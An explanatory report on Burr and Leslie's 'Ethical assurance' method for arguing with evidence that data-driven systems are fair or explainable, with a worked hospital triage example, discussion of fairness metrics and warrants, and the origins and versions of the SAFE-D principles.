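# Burr and Leslie's "Ethical Assurance" Paper and the SAFE-D Principles

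## What problem does the paper set out to solve?

Ethical assurance is a method for arguing, with evidence, that a data-driven system has ethical properties such as fairness or explainability. It adapts the safety case, a structured argument that engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write to show that a system is safe enough to use. The method comes from Christopher Burr and David Leslie's paper *Ethical assurance*, published in *AI and Ethics* in 2022. The SAFE-D principles are a list of ethical goals for such arguments: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data. They were developed alongside the paper, and UK government guidance now uses them.

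Burr and Leslie wrote the paper at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national centre for data science and AI research. Burr's PhilPeople profile lists him as an Ethics Fellow whose field is the philosophy of cognitive science. Leslie was the institute's Ethics Theme Lead, according to a profile on the technology trade body techUK's website, and had already written the government's 2019 guidance on responsible AI in the public sector.

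Burr and Leslie's preprint, *Ethical Assurance*, is dated 12 October 2021. The journal received the manuscript eight days later, accepted it on 21 May 2022 and published it online on 22 June 2022. The paper then appeared in the 2023 volume (volume 3, pages 73–98), so citations to "Burr and Leslie 2022" and "Burr and Leslie 2023" refer to the same text. The preprint differs somewhat from the published paper, with a longer introduction to safety arguments for newcomers and blunter criticism of other people's tools. It also introduces its model of an AI project only when it gets to the method, while the published paper sets out the model first.

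### How an assurance case works

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses it for the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a document or an organisation. Argument-based assurance does this through an explicit argument. Burr and Leslie define it as using structured argumentation to assure another party that the available evidence warrants a claim, or a set of related claims, about a property of a system. The other party is usually someone who did not build the system, such as a regulator or a customer, and needs to see the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

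An assurance case is the document or diagram that sets out such an argument with its evidence. Burr and Leslie take their definition from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), which defines an assurance case as a convincing argument, backed by evidence, that in a specified use and setting a system will "operate as intended". An assurance case is called a safety case when its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that in some industries the regulator grants a safety certificate only when it is satisfied with the argument in the safety case.

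Burr and Leslie reprint an example from the SCSC standard, which uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In this graphical language, claims are rectangles, reasoning steps are parallelograms, references to evidence are circles, and arrows connect them. Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, and it can express an argument on any subject.

The example is a safety case for an unnamed control system. At the top stands the goal, that the control system is "acceptably safe to operate". Two notes beside the goal fix its context: one refers to the system's operating role, the other to the definition of the system. Below the goal come two supporting claims. One is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every hazard they identified. The other is that they developed the software to a safety integrity level appropriate to the hazards. (A safety integrity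 level, or SIL, is a grade of engineering rigour from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.)

Each of these claims then breaks down into smaller claims that a reader can check. The hazard claim has one part for each hazard. The first is that hazard H1 no longer exists, supported by formal verification, a mathematical proof about how the system behaves. The others are that hazard H2 has a probability below one in a million per year and hazard H3 below one in a thousand. A fault tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it, supports both figures. The software claim has one part for each component, stating that developers built the primary protection system to SIL 4 and the secondary one to SIL 2. Evidence about the development process supports both parts.

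The diagram also shows what the argument assumes. "Acceptably" is defined by a set of tolerability targets, which the diagram cites as context, so anyone who doubts that one in a thousand is good enough for H3 has to look there. An oval marked with the letter A contains the assumption that engineers have identified all the hazards, and nothing in the diagram supports it. The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) identifies another weak point. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether SIL 4 and SIL 2 are the right levels for these hazards, and the developers might then have to add a justification. The SCSC's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?* says the notation improves debate and speeds up agreement among developers, assessors and certifiers, though it gives no figures. The standard says that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

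### The complaint about documentation and audits

Around 2020, AI ethics had many principles but few ways to apply them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued statements of principle, and notes that critics found such statements vague and hard to enforce. Researchers responded with practical tools, many of them forms of documentation. A datasheet records how a dataset was created, what it contains, its intended use and who maintains it. A model card reports how a trained model performs. Other researchers proposed audits.

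Burr and Leslie call these tools "provisional attempts" at closing the gap between principles and practice, and say that each can play a valuable role. But they object that documentation stays "too far above, and outside of" the work it describes. For example, a team that never talked to the people its model will affect could still fill in an accurate model card for a badly conceived product. Burr and Leslie extend the objection to audits and to schemes for traceability and reviewability, which they say "show up on the scene a moment too late". They argue that the culture of organisations and the habits of the people in them have to change, and that this change has to start inside a project and continue through all its stages. They were harsher in the preprint, where they wrote that the documentation tools were "nowhere near enough".

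Burr and Leslie's charge of lateness is unfair to at least one of its targets, the internal audit proposed by Raji and colleagues. That audit runs throughout development and before launch, and it can lead a company to abandon a product. Raji and colleagues proposed it because they had much the same complaint about external audits, which tend to happen after a system has already harmed its users. Burr and Leslie's objection still partly applies, because a dedicated audit team checks the work against principles the company has already declared, whereas they want the developers themselves to do the ethical thinking and to work out with affected people what the principles mean. They support the charge with general reasoning about the tools, and describe no project in which a team completed its datasheets and audits and still missed a harm that earlier reflection would have caught.

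Burr and Leslie's complaint about disorder is more persuasive. They say that bias-mitigation software, interpretability tools, model cards and audits together form a "disorganised toolbox" with little unifying purpose. A team with a model card, a bias test and an audit report still lacks a statement of what the three documents jointly prove. An assurance case would supply that statement, with the documents as its evidence, and they note that model reports often contain the information such a case needs. The need persists, and in 2024 the UK government was still telling organisations that no single technique would be enough and that they should combine several.

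### Three gaps in work on assuring machine learning

Safety researchers had already begun applying assurance to machine learning. Burr and Leslie build on that work but find its scope too narrow in three ways.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods that can generate evidence that a machine-learning component is sufficiently safe for its intended use. Burr and Leslie call the survey impressive, but its lifecycle starts too late in a project. It begins with data collection, and by then somebody has decided that a model is the right response to the problem and what the model should predict. Ashmore and colleagues treat such decisions as requirements set by the wider system, just as a classifier of British road signs gets its requirements from those of a self-driving car.

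That is reasonable for road signs, but Burr and Leslie's example from children's social care is harder. A team that wants to identify children "at risk" might train its model to predict which children go into care within six months of a visit from child protective services. Whether going into care is a fair proxy for being at risk is partly an ethical question, and testing how accurately the model predicts care placements does not address it. Historical discrimination can also enter at this early stage and affect every later one.

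Burr and Leslie also object that the literature looks for technical fixes to social problems, as when developers offer fairness software as a "solution" to injustice. They point to contact-tracing systems, many of which failed, and argue that public money is often wasted because a system lacks a social licence, meaning the public's acceptance of it as legitimate. This example concerns a public health technology, so it is weak evidence against the assurance researchers, and the objection applies to some of them more than others. Ashmore and colleagues keep to technical methods, but Brundage and colleagues, a group of 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, go beyond them. Their report catalogues ways to check AI developers' claims, starting with institutional ones: third-party audits, "red team" exercises that look for ways to misuse a system, rewards for people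 who report bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of information about AI incidents.

The third gap, which Burr and Leslie think is perhaps the most important for their purposes, is that the literature covers few goals, mainly safety and security. They find this understandable in an industry that has to satisfy regulators, but unsustainable, because companies that do only what is necessary can drag one another into a race to the bottom. They cite the privacy scandals in digital advertising.

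Burr and Leslie's main illustration is Ward and Habli's *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2020). It offers an argument pattern, a reusable template for the claims and evidence that a certain kind of case needs. The pattern supports the claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable", meaning that a particular audience can understand it well enough in a particular setting and at a particular time. Burr and Leslie agree that this claim has ethical significance, but they question the reason for making it, which is that developers must show that the system is safe to operate. This reason ties interpretability to a clear outcome but separates it from other reasons for wanting it, such as respect for a person's autonomy or informed consent. For example, a case that is only about safety could include a doctor's need for an explanation to catch the model's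 mistakes but leave out a patient's need for one to decide whether to accept a treatment.

In a footnote, Burr and Leslie concede that the pattern might serve wider goals, because Ward and Habli tell developers to begin by asking why their project needs interpretability. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, supports this concession. It lists informed consent and protection against unfair models among the benefits of interpretability, though it describes interpretability as ultimately one way to assure that systems will be sufficiently safe. The pattern could therefore have supported an ethical goal, even though Ward and Habli built it for safety.

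Brundage and colleagues had come closer still. They deal with fairness and privacy as well as safety and security, and in an appendix on assurance cases, one example of a high-level claim is that "this system was developed in accordance with our organization's ethical principles" and relevant laws. They write that substantiating such a claim would probably take a wide variety of mechanisms, but they don't develop the point. Burr and Leslie acknowledge the appendix and add a worked-out method for making this kind of argument.

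### From safe to ethical

Burr and Leslie define ethical assurance as a process of using structured argumentation to provide "reviewable assurance" that the available evidence warrants a set of normative claims about a system's ethical properties. A normative claim, such as "this tool treats patients fairly", involves a judgement about what is right or good. Most of the wording comes from their definition of argument-based assurance, but they added "reviewable" so that other people can contest the argument. They do not think a project can claim moral legitimacy unless people can contest its argument and those affected by the system participate.

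Burr and Leslie illustrate why safety and reliability are not enough with the example of a power station that runs safely and reliably in certain respects while its pollution harms the environment. The example comes from Raji and colleagues, who used it to distinguish audits of a system's reliability from audits of the harm it does to society. Burr and Leslie grant that a broader notion of safety could include pollution, but they observe that what counts as "safety" in an industry tends to follow that industry's priorities, such as compliance with technical or legal standards. The SCSC definition of an assurance case leaves room for the same omission, because a station that emits as much smoke as its designers expected is operating as intended.

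## How is an ethical assurance case built?

Burr and Leslie want a team to write its assurance case while it builds the system, so they begin with a model of the project lifecycle, which divides a data or AI project into three stages. The team faces ethical decisions at every stage, and the table gives an example for each.

| Stage | Activities | An ethical decision |
|---|---|---|
| Project design | Project planning; problem formulation; data extraction or procurement; data analysis | Is going into care within six months a fair proxy for a child being "at risk"? |
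| Model development | Preprocessing and feature engineering; model selection and training; model testing and validation; model documentation | May a diagnostic model leave out indicators of deprivation? |
| System deployment | System implementation; user training; system use and monitoring; model updating or deprovisioning (withdrawal from use) | How far may performance slip before the team retrains or withdraws the model? |

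The stages overlap because one piece of work can belong to two of them. A team that sorts patients into ethnic categories while cleaning its data is still making design choices, even though it has started developing the model. Engineers who put a model into production are both finishing its development and starting its deployment. The lifecycle is circular because its last activity can lead back to its first, as when a team withdraws an outdated model and has to plan a new one.

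*Presenting Trustworthy Assurance*, the Alan Turing Institute's later account of the method for digital mental healthcare, adds that responsibility for a system continues after launch. In one example, an organisation buys a ready-trained speech recognition model for an online counselling service. Another company has already done everything from data collection to documentation, and the buyer can use the lifecycle to see where its own responsibilities meet that company's.

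### Reflect, act, justify

The team follows three steps, which Burr and Leslie call "reflect, act, justify". It reflects by choosing ethical goals and working out which properties the project and the system need to meet them. It acts by doing the work that produces those properties, and justifies by assembling evidence of that work into an argument. The team repeats these steps throughout the lifecycle because what it learns will change its first answers.

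The argument has five parts:

- The **top-level normative goal** is the ethical claim at the head of the case.
- **Property claims** describe the system, or how the team ran the project, and support the goal.
- The **warrant** is the assumption that justifies the step from a piece of evidence to a claim.
- An **evidential claim** states what a piece of evidence shows.
- The **evidential artefact** is the evidence itself, such as a test report.

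A team usually starts with the goal and finds the evidence later, while a reader checking the argument works from the evidence up to the goal.

### The hospital triage tool

Burr and Leslie illustrate the parts with a hypothetical hospital tool. Its algorithm uses each incoming patient's symptoms and physiological measurements to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate, and offers guidance to the healthcare practitioner. The team worries that the tool could make health outcomes less equal, because it may classify some kinds of patient differently from others and its output will influence diagnosis and treatment.

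After talking with patients and other stakeholders, the team concludes that explainability matters too, since patients need to understand a decision before they can consent to it. The team can relate the two goals in four ways. It can make fairness the main goal with explainability beneath it, or the reverse. It can also treat them as equals that share some supporting claims, or write two separate cases. Burr and Leslie make fairness the main goal, for simplicity.

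"This decision support tool is fair" is too vague to be a goal because it leaves "fair" undefined. The team's first attempt is "The use of the decision support tool helps advance health equity." This still omits who uses the tool and where. The corrected goal names the system (the decision support tool), the context (healthcare professionals using it in a formal healthcare setting) and the normative goal (health equity), and the team attaches a fuller description of each. It also replaces "helps" with "can help", a change Burr and Leslie do not discuss. This makes the goal easier to meet, since a tool that can help under good conditions may not help in a particular hospital.

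Once the goal is set, the team goes through the project lifecycle and asks where the project could fall short of that goal. For example, if many local patients have poor working conditions, the team checks whether the model includes variables that measure this risk. If it finds a gap during problem formulation, it can still change its plans for collecting data, or abandon the project if it decides that the risks outweigh the benefits.

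One problem the team identifies is diagnostic access bias. People differ in how easily they can reach and afford healthcare, so those with poor access may be missing from the training data, which would then misrepresent how common a disease is. The team asks clinicians and social care workers who know the site where the data originated to look for this bias. It then writes a property claim stating that it consulted a panel of experts to "independently assess" the dataset and to ensure that the effect of bias "has been minimised" before model development.

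Burr and Leslie note that this claim cannot support the goal alone, and that the case also needs claims about, for example, which types of bias the panel assessed. The sentence also combines two claims that need different evidence. Minutes of the meeting could prove that the panel met and examined the data, but to prove that the bias is now small, the team would have to compare the data with the population that the hospital serves.

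One artefact, such as a datasheet, can support several claims. In the triage case, an equality impact assessment from the start of the project supports two claims about how the team ran it, and the case would cite the relevant section for each. How much evidence is needed depends partly on the audience. A reviewer who trusts the team may accept a plain statement where an external auditor would ask for the document.

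### Why evidence needs a warrant

The idea of a warrant comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work on the structure of arguments strongly influenced argument-based assurance. In Burr and Leslie's example, you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is very likely at the door. The knock supports that conclusion only because you expect your friend at this time.

In the triage case, the team claims that the model's outputs are fair because it trained the model with a fairness constraint, a rule that pushes the model to treat groups alike in a specified respect. The team cites the results of that process as evidence. The results support the claim only if the constraint was reliable and appropriate.

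An example invented for this report shows how much this step matters. Suppose the tool catches 180 of the 200 patients who deteriorate in group A and 70 of the 100 who deteriorate in group B. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it catches, is 90% in group A and 70% in group B. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but whether the tool is fair still depends on how the team defines fairness.

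| Notion of fairness | What it requires | Result for the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | The same sensitivity in both groups | Fails, at 90% against 70% |
| Sufficiency | Patients with the same risk score deteriorate at the same rate in both groups | Unknown without the scores |
| Progress on current practice | More patients caught in both groups, and a smaller gap | Unknown without figures for triage by staff alone |

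Suppose also that staff working without the tool catch 160 of the 200 patients in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. In that case, the tool helps both groups and narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 20. A team that defines health equity as improvement on current practice could call this a success, while a team that requires equal opportunity would call it a failure.

A better model would not always remove the need to choose a fairness metric. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, studied models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They note that when admission rates differ between groups, no model can satisfy both sufficiency and separation (equal error rates across groups). The choice of metric is therefore a matter of policy, as *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*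 puts it, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

A team that has chosen a metric still needs a warrant for its test. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a deterioration model for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia without showing its alerts to staff. The model detected 73% of 99 critical events one to 24 hours ahead. The researchers checked for bias by testing whether sensitivity differed between groups, including racial groups. But only 29 white patients and 15 Black patients had a critical event, and a significance test can easily miss a large difference when the numbers are this small. Anyone who cites such a test as evidence of fairness has to show that it could have detected a large difference.

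### Does it matter who chose the constraint?

In Burr and Leslie's sample warrant, the team's fairness constraint is legitimate because a representative group of stakeholders and experts selected it in a deliberative dialogue as the most appropriate way to put the project's notion of fairness into practice.

The stakeholders' involvement is a good reason to accept the choice of fairness constraint, since the people affected helped decide what fairness should mean, but it doesn't show that the constraint worked. Even if they asked for equal sensitivity, the tool could still detect 90% of cases in one group and 70% in the other. To support the claim that the outputs are fair, the case needs a second warrant that the team measured the chosen kind of fairness on patients like those the hospital will treat, and that any remaining gap is acceptably small.

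A constraint has to be tested to find out how well it works, because stakeholders cannot determine this by deliberating. Lett and colleagues tested two on 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department in Boston. Without a constraint, the model missed an average of 14.2% of admitted patients across groups defined by both ethnicity and gender. A constraint that protected ethnicity and gender separately reduced this to 13.2%, and one that protected their combinations reduced it to 12.5%. Most of the errors remained with either constraint.

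The warrant's premise can also be hard to satisfy. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), researchers asked 18 people without technical expertise which fairness metrics they preferred and found no consensus. Only one participant selected equal opportunity, a commonly used metric. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of credit decisions, only six participants applied the same metric to every feature they had selected, such as nationality. Stakeholders may not want to pick from a ready-made list. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) cites recent findings that they need and prefer custom metrics.

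The 18 people in *EARN Fairness* gave these preferences before any negotiation, so the results don't refute Burr and Leslie's expectation that dialogue will build consensus. But the results do mean that the claim "stakeholders selected it" should come with a record of who disagreed and how the group settled the disagreement.

### Evidence of process and evidence of outcomes

Burr and Leslie's sustainability example has the same weakness as the sample warrant. A team adopts sustainability as its goal, which requires it, among other things, to keep considering how its system could harm people. During planning, the team carries out an impact assessment. Burr and Leslie write that the assessment justifies the claim that, in the design phase, "the goal of sustainability has been ascertained". The assessment is evidence that the team thought about harm, but the same document would exist whether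 or not the system later harmed anyone. The claim covers only the design phase, when the team has no outcomes to measure, and a case for the finished system would need evidence of outcomes.

Safety engineers have already debated whether developers can support a safety claim by following a prescribed process. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, criticised standards that allow this. The standards do so because testing can take too long. The most critical aviation software is allowed to fail only about once in a billion flying hours, and by one estimate a test to demonstrate that rate would take 114,155 years. Habli and colleagues reply that a good process does not necessarily produce a good product, so the main argument should be about how the software behaves. Evidence about the process then gives a reason to trust the test results, for example by showing that the testers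 were independent of the designers.

For the triage tool, sensitivity in each group is evidence of an outcome, and a record of who ran the test and on which patients makes that evidence credible. Unlike safety goals, some ethical goals are partly about process. If respecting patients includes giving them a say, a record of consulting them directly supports that part of the goal.

The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a claim that a system is "sufficiently robust". The supporting argument is that developers trained it on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make it fail. The training is a step the developers took to make the system robust, but only a test could show that they succeeded.

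The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, software that grew out of Burr and Leslie's method, separates justifications from evidence more clearly. Its *Element Types Guide* classes "Fairness metrics were selected based on stakeholder consultation workshops" as a justification, a note on why part of the argument is appropriate. The guide's examples of evidence include an audit that found similar rates of favourable outcomes across groups.

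### Judging the evidence

Burr and Leslie borrow three tests for evidence from the law. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim. It is material if it could affect the result, so a fact that nobody disputes may be relevant but immaterial. It is admissible if no further rule excludes it, such as the courts' rule against hearsay. A reviewer also has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, first for each claim and then for the case as a whole. Burr and Leslie say they can't give a general answer about specific pieces of evidence, and unlike a court they have no settled rules of admissibility. The TEA Platform glossary has a simpler list: relevance, reliability and sufficiency.

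People can disagree about whether evidence is even relevant to a claim. The Alan Turing Institute imagines a therapy chatbot for service members returning from deployment. Its developers claim that it is an accessible alternative to a human therapist, and they cite the service members' ratings of its avatar as evidence. A reviewer could object that the ratings show only that the avatar is friendly and realistic.

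Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter test, that evidence should discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure that they describe is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

where *p* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and *q* the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Take the claim that the triage team's fairness constraint worked. A record of the stakeholders' choice is equally likely either way, so its weight is zero. Suppose that a test showing equal sensitivity has a probability of 0.8 if the constraint worked and 0.1 if it did not. Its weight is then 0.7 divided by 0.9, or about 0.78. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements and think that asking the question informally brings much of the benefit.

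### Active enquiry and defeasibility

A team should not be the only judge of its own evidence. Burr and Leslie cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued in her BBC Reith Lectures that a society in which people can place trust needs ways to "actively check one another's claims". She conceded that most people find such checking hard. In Burr and Leslie's version, which they call active enquiry, the team presents its argument to stakeholders in a conversation where they can question it. Trade secrets and a lack of technical knowledge can make this difficult. Burr and Leslie also worry that automated documentation could leave developers out of touch with their own project and overwhelm everyone else with documents.

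Burr and Leslie adopt a phased approach from the safety engineer Tim Kelly so that the team can show stakeholders the case early and let them question it. The preliminary version outlines the objectives and the evidence that the team expects to gather. The interim version reflects what the team has learned about the design, and the operational version adds evidence from testing and implementation. Burr and Leslie connect the last phase back to the first, because a use of data that people accept today may become unacceptable as social norms change.

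Every ethical assurance case is therefore defeasible, meaning that a reader can reasonably accept it now and reject it later, when new evidence or a better objection appears. Burr and Leslie call this "a feature (and not a bug)". The social effects of many technologies become clear only in use, so ignoring this uncertainty would show a lack of humility. Defeasibility also gives teams a reason to involve affected people and to build the case in phases.

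This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it is less help to a hospital deciding whether the case is strong enough to switch the tool on. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a standard for that decision, which they call indefeasibility. Developers meet it when they have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The standard permits residual doubts, as long as the developers have examined them and made a conscious decision about them. It requires developers to search thoroughly for "defeaters", the specific reasons why an argument might fail, and to record each one and its answer in the case.

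Burr and Leslie invite objections, but none of their five parts is meant for recording them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and designed a form for this. Each card records what the objection, or "defeater", is, who raised it and when, where in the system it applies, why it matters and how the team will deal with it. A card for the triage tool might record that the sensitivity figures hold unless the patients with the poorest access to care are missing from the test data. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies but have left user studies for later.

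Indefeasibility is harder to reach in ethics than in engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby want the supporting claims to guarantee the claim above them, which requires showing that the list of supporting claims is complete. In a safety case, that means showing that engineers have found all the hazards. In the triage case, the team would have to show that its list covers everything health equity requires, and people can disagree about that even after seeing all the evidence.

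### Simplicity over expressive power

In their preprint, Burr and Leslie list six main elements of Goal Structuring Notation: goals, solutions (the evidence), strategies, contexts, assumptions and justifications. Their own notation has fewer elements because they want people who are not engineers to take part. The Alan Turing Institute gives the same reason for leaving the formal detail out of its mental health project, where it expected "barriers to comprehension". Burr and Leslie did not test whether lay readers find the simpler diagrams easier to follow.

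This simplicity can make assumptions easier to miss. In the control-system example, the unsupported assumption about hazards is easy to spot because it has its own symbol. In an ethical assurance case, the team has to spell out such an assumption in the warrant, and the Turing Institute's later list of elements has no separate warrant. The TEA Platform has since brought back strategies, assumptions and justifications. Users can attach assumptions and justifications to goals, claims and strategies but not to evidence, so a team has to attach its explanation of why a test result supports a claim to the claim itself.

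## What are the SAFE-D principles, and where did they come from?

Burr and Leslie do not use the name SAFE-D or set out a fixed list of principles in their paper. In the abstract, they give sustainability, accountability, transparency, fairness and explainability as examples of principles a team might adopt as goals. In the introduction they drop transparency, leaving four principles whose initials spell SAFE, but they never add a D for data. The full list developed in other documents, most of them by Leslie, Burr and their colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute.

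### From FAST to SAFE-D

Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, gave public sector teams a different list, the "FAST Track Principles" of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. These guide how a team builds a system. A more basic set, the "SUM Values" of respect, connect, care and protect, helps the team decide whether the project is ethically permissible. Leslie gives the FAST principles different roles. People use accountability and transparency to justify a system and hold its makers responsible, whereas fairness and sustainability are qualities of the system that its makers have to answer for.

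This guide already contains much of the later content of SAFE-D under other headings. Leslie treats good data as part of fairness, and asks whether the data are representative, sufficient, recent, relevant and from a sound source. The technical side of sustainability requires a system to be safe, accurate, reliable, secure and robust. Accountability divides into answerability and auditability. Leslie also tells teams to "continuously reflect, act, and justify", and Burr and Leslie later built their method around these three steps.

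The name SAFE-D came from a proposal to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that was preparing a legal framework for AI. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) combines four processes: a preliminary risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, an impact assessment and an assurance case. The first three help a team find and evaluate possible harms, and the assurance case shows what the team did to prevent them. To help teams choose goals for the case, the proposal lists the "SAFE-D goals": safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and data quality, integrity, protection and privacy. Explainability replaced transparency, and data, previously part of fairness, became a separate goal.

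They submitted the Council of Europe proposal in September 2021, a month before the date on the *Ethical Assurance* preprint. The published version mentions a meeting held that December, so they edited it after submission, and the SAFE-D name may have been added late. The name was in use by early 2022, when Burr presented the "SAFED Principles" in the slides *Project Lifecycle* (2022). Burr made sustainability the heading and safety one of its core attributes, the narrower qualities that specify a principle, which reversed the arrangement in the proposal.

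Later sources often give an earlier date. The Open Source Initiative's webinar page, *Operationalising the SAFE-D principles for Open Source AI*, credits the principles to "Leslie, 2019". In *Safe, ethical, and open research in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), Whitaker says that Leslie developed them at the Turing Institute in 2019. The 2019 guide supports this only in part. It has neither the name nor the list of five, but several of its definitions, including those of reliability, security and robustness, reappear almost word for word in the Council of Europe proposal. The proposal is therefore the better source to cite for the list itself. In its November 2022 report on digital mental healthcare, the Alan Turing Institute called the proposal the most comprehensive account of the framework.

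In the same report, the Alan Turing Institute says that the principles started from the typical harms and benefits of data-driven technology, unlike frameworks that import or revise the principles of biomedical ethics. This overstates the difference. Leslie's guide opens with a table of harms, from discrimination to invasions of privacy, but Leslie also writes that the moral vocabulary of AI ethics draws mainly on bioethics and human rights, and the SUM Values combine elements of both. The Institute also describes the principles as "refined and validated in a wide range of domains" but doesn't explain what the validation involved.

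### Which version?

The wording of the first and last items has kept changing. Two more versions appear in a training course, *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Burr, Fischer and Rincon, 2023), and in *SAFE-D Principles* (2025), guidance the Alan Turing Institute produced with UK Ministry of Justice staff.

| Version | S | D |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe proposal, submitted September 2021 | Safety | Data quality, integrity, protection and privacy |
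| Burr's slides, 2022 | Sustainability | Data quality, integrity and protection |
| Mental health report, November 2022 | Sustainability | Data quality, integrity, protection and privacy |
| Training course, March 2023 | Sustainability | Data stewardship |
| Open Source Initiative webinar, undated | Safety and sustainability | Data quality, integrity, protection and privacy |
| Ministry of Justice guidance, June 2025 | Sustainability | Data responsibility |

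The changes to S make little practical difference, because S covers security, robustness, reliability and accuracy whichever word it stands for. The changes to D matter more. In the Council of Europe proposal, 20 of the 40 properties concern data, while the 2025 guidance has only four named attributes for data, along with a passage on legal and policy obligations. Data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than the task needs) was a separate property in 2021 and is no longer a named attribute, though data protection law still requires it.

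### What the five principles mean

The table follows the 2025 guidance, with the meanings in shortened form.

| Principle | What it asks for | Core attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | A system that is safe now and remains so in the long term | Safety; security; robustness; reliability; accuracy and performance |
| Accountability | Openness about what the team did and why, with clear responsibility for it | Traceability; answerability; auditability; accessibility; clear data provenance and lineage |
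| Fairness | No discrimination, and attention to everyone whose rights or interests are at stake | Bias mitigation; diversity and inclusivity; non-discrimination; equality |
| Explainability | People who can explain how the system behaves | Interpretability; responsible model selection; accessible rationale explanation; implementation and user training; reproducibility |
| Data responsibility | Suitable data, well managed and lawfully used | Responsible data management; adequacy of quantity and quality; source integrity and measurement accuracy; timeliness and recency |

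Sustainability in SAFE-D chiefly means lasting safety, rather than the small environmental footprint that "sustainable AI" usually suggests. A safe system is secure, meaning it resists unauthorised changes and protects confidential information; robust, meaning it works under difficult conditions such as an attack or a user's mistake; and reliable, meaning it behaves as its designers intended. To keep it safe, the team continues to watch for harm after launch, for example by checking whether the population has changed since the team collected the training data. Leslie and colleagues mention a system's ecological footprint only to say that sustainability goes beyond it, and the 2025 definition leaves it out. A team that cares about energy use would therefore have to add its own claim about it.

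Accountability includes answerability, which concerns who is responsible for an automated outcome, and auditability, which concerns how those people show that they acted responsibly. Accountability does not always require full openness. Leslie and colleagues accept that in a confidential project, clear roles and responsibilities may have to partly substitute for publication.

The fairness attributes include both activities by the project team (bias mitigation and the inclusion of diverse voices) and outcomes of its system (non-discrimination and equality), so a case for fairness needs evidence of both.

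Explainability is broader than interpretability, which concerns how and why a model reached a particular result. Whether anyone can explain the system also depends on the rest of the technology around the model and on its users' expertise, which is why the list includes user training. This training should warn users against both trusting the system too much (decision-automation bias) and dismissing it out of distrust (automation-distrust bias).

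The main distinction for data is between quality and integrity. Quality concerns the state of the dataset at a given moment, such as whether it is accurate and representative, while integrity concerns how people look after it over the life of the project. A dataset can therefore be accurate today and still lack the records needed to confirm that.

The boundaries between the principles are loose. Reproducibility, the ability of others to repeat the team's steps and get the same result, came under accountability in 2021 but comes under explainability in the 2025 guidance. Leslie and colleagues say that some properties serve several goals, so the list works better as a set of prompts than as a classification.

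### Starting points, not instructions

Burr and Leslie describe ethical principles as starting points for deliberation. Their account comes mainly from principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed, in which a few general principles frame the discussion of particular cases. They quote the view that people should treat principles "less as firm directives that are applied and more as general guidelines". (They attribute the words to Beauchamp and Childress, but their reference leads to a chapter by Beauchamp and DeGrazia.)

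On this view, a team has to specify a principle by working out what it requires in a particular setting. Burr and Leslie illustrate this with two chatbots, one that supports children's education and one that helps assess people with mental health disorders. Both teams want to respect individual autonomy. Burr and Leslie do not say what this would involve for the educational chatbot, but it might mean letting a child work out an answer instead of supplying it. In mental healthcare, a professional may have to restrict the freedom of someone with a severe disorder, but can still provide care in a way that respects that person's autonomy.

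Burr and Leslie conclude that principles bind only as *pro tanto* reasons, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. The mental health example does not quite show this. If the professional respects the patient's autonomy throughout, they have only interpreted the principle for a hard case, and nothing has outweighed it. In an assurance case, a team that has interpreted autonomy to fit its setting can claim to have respected it, but if the team has overridden autonomy for the sake of safety, it should say so and defend the decision.

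The law also limits when a team can let other considerations outweigh these principles. The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes principles, which are not absolute, from rules such as legal requirements, but some of the SAFE-D principles are both. Leslie pointed out in 2019 that fairness, accountability and transparency are also principles of data protection law, so a team that processes personal data has to comply with them however much ethical weight it gives them.

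Burr and Leslie use the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium to explain how deliberation can justify a judgement. People compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise either until the two fit together. Suppose a team believes that fairness means ignoring ethnicity, then finds that a model without this information misses more patients in one ethnic group. If this difference seems unfair, the team can reconcile its beliefs by changing its definition of fairness or deciding that the difference is acceptable.

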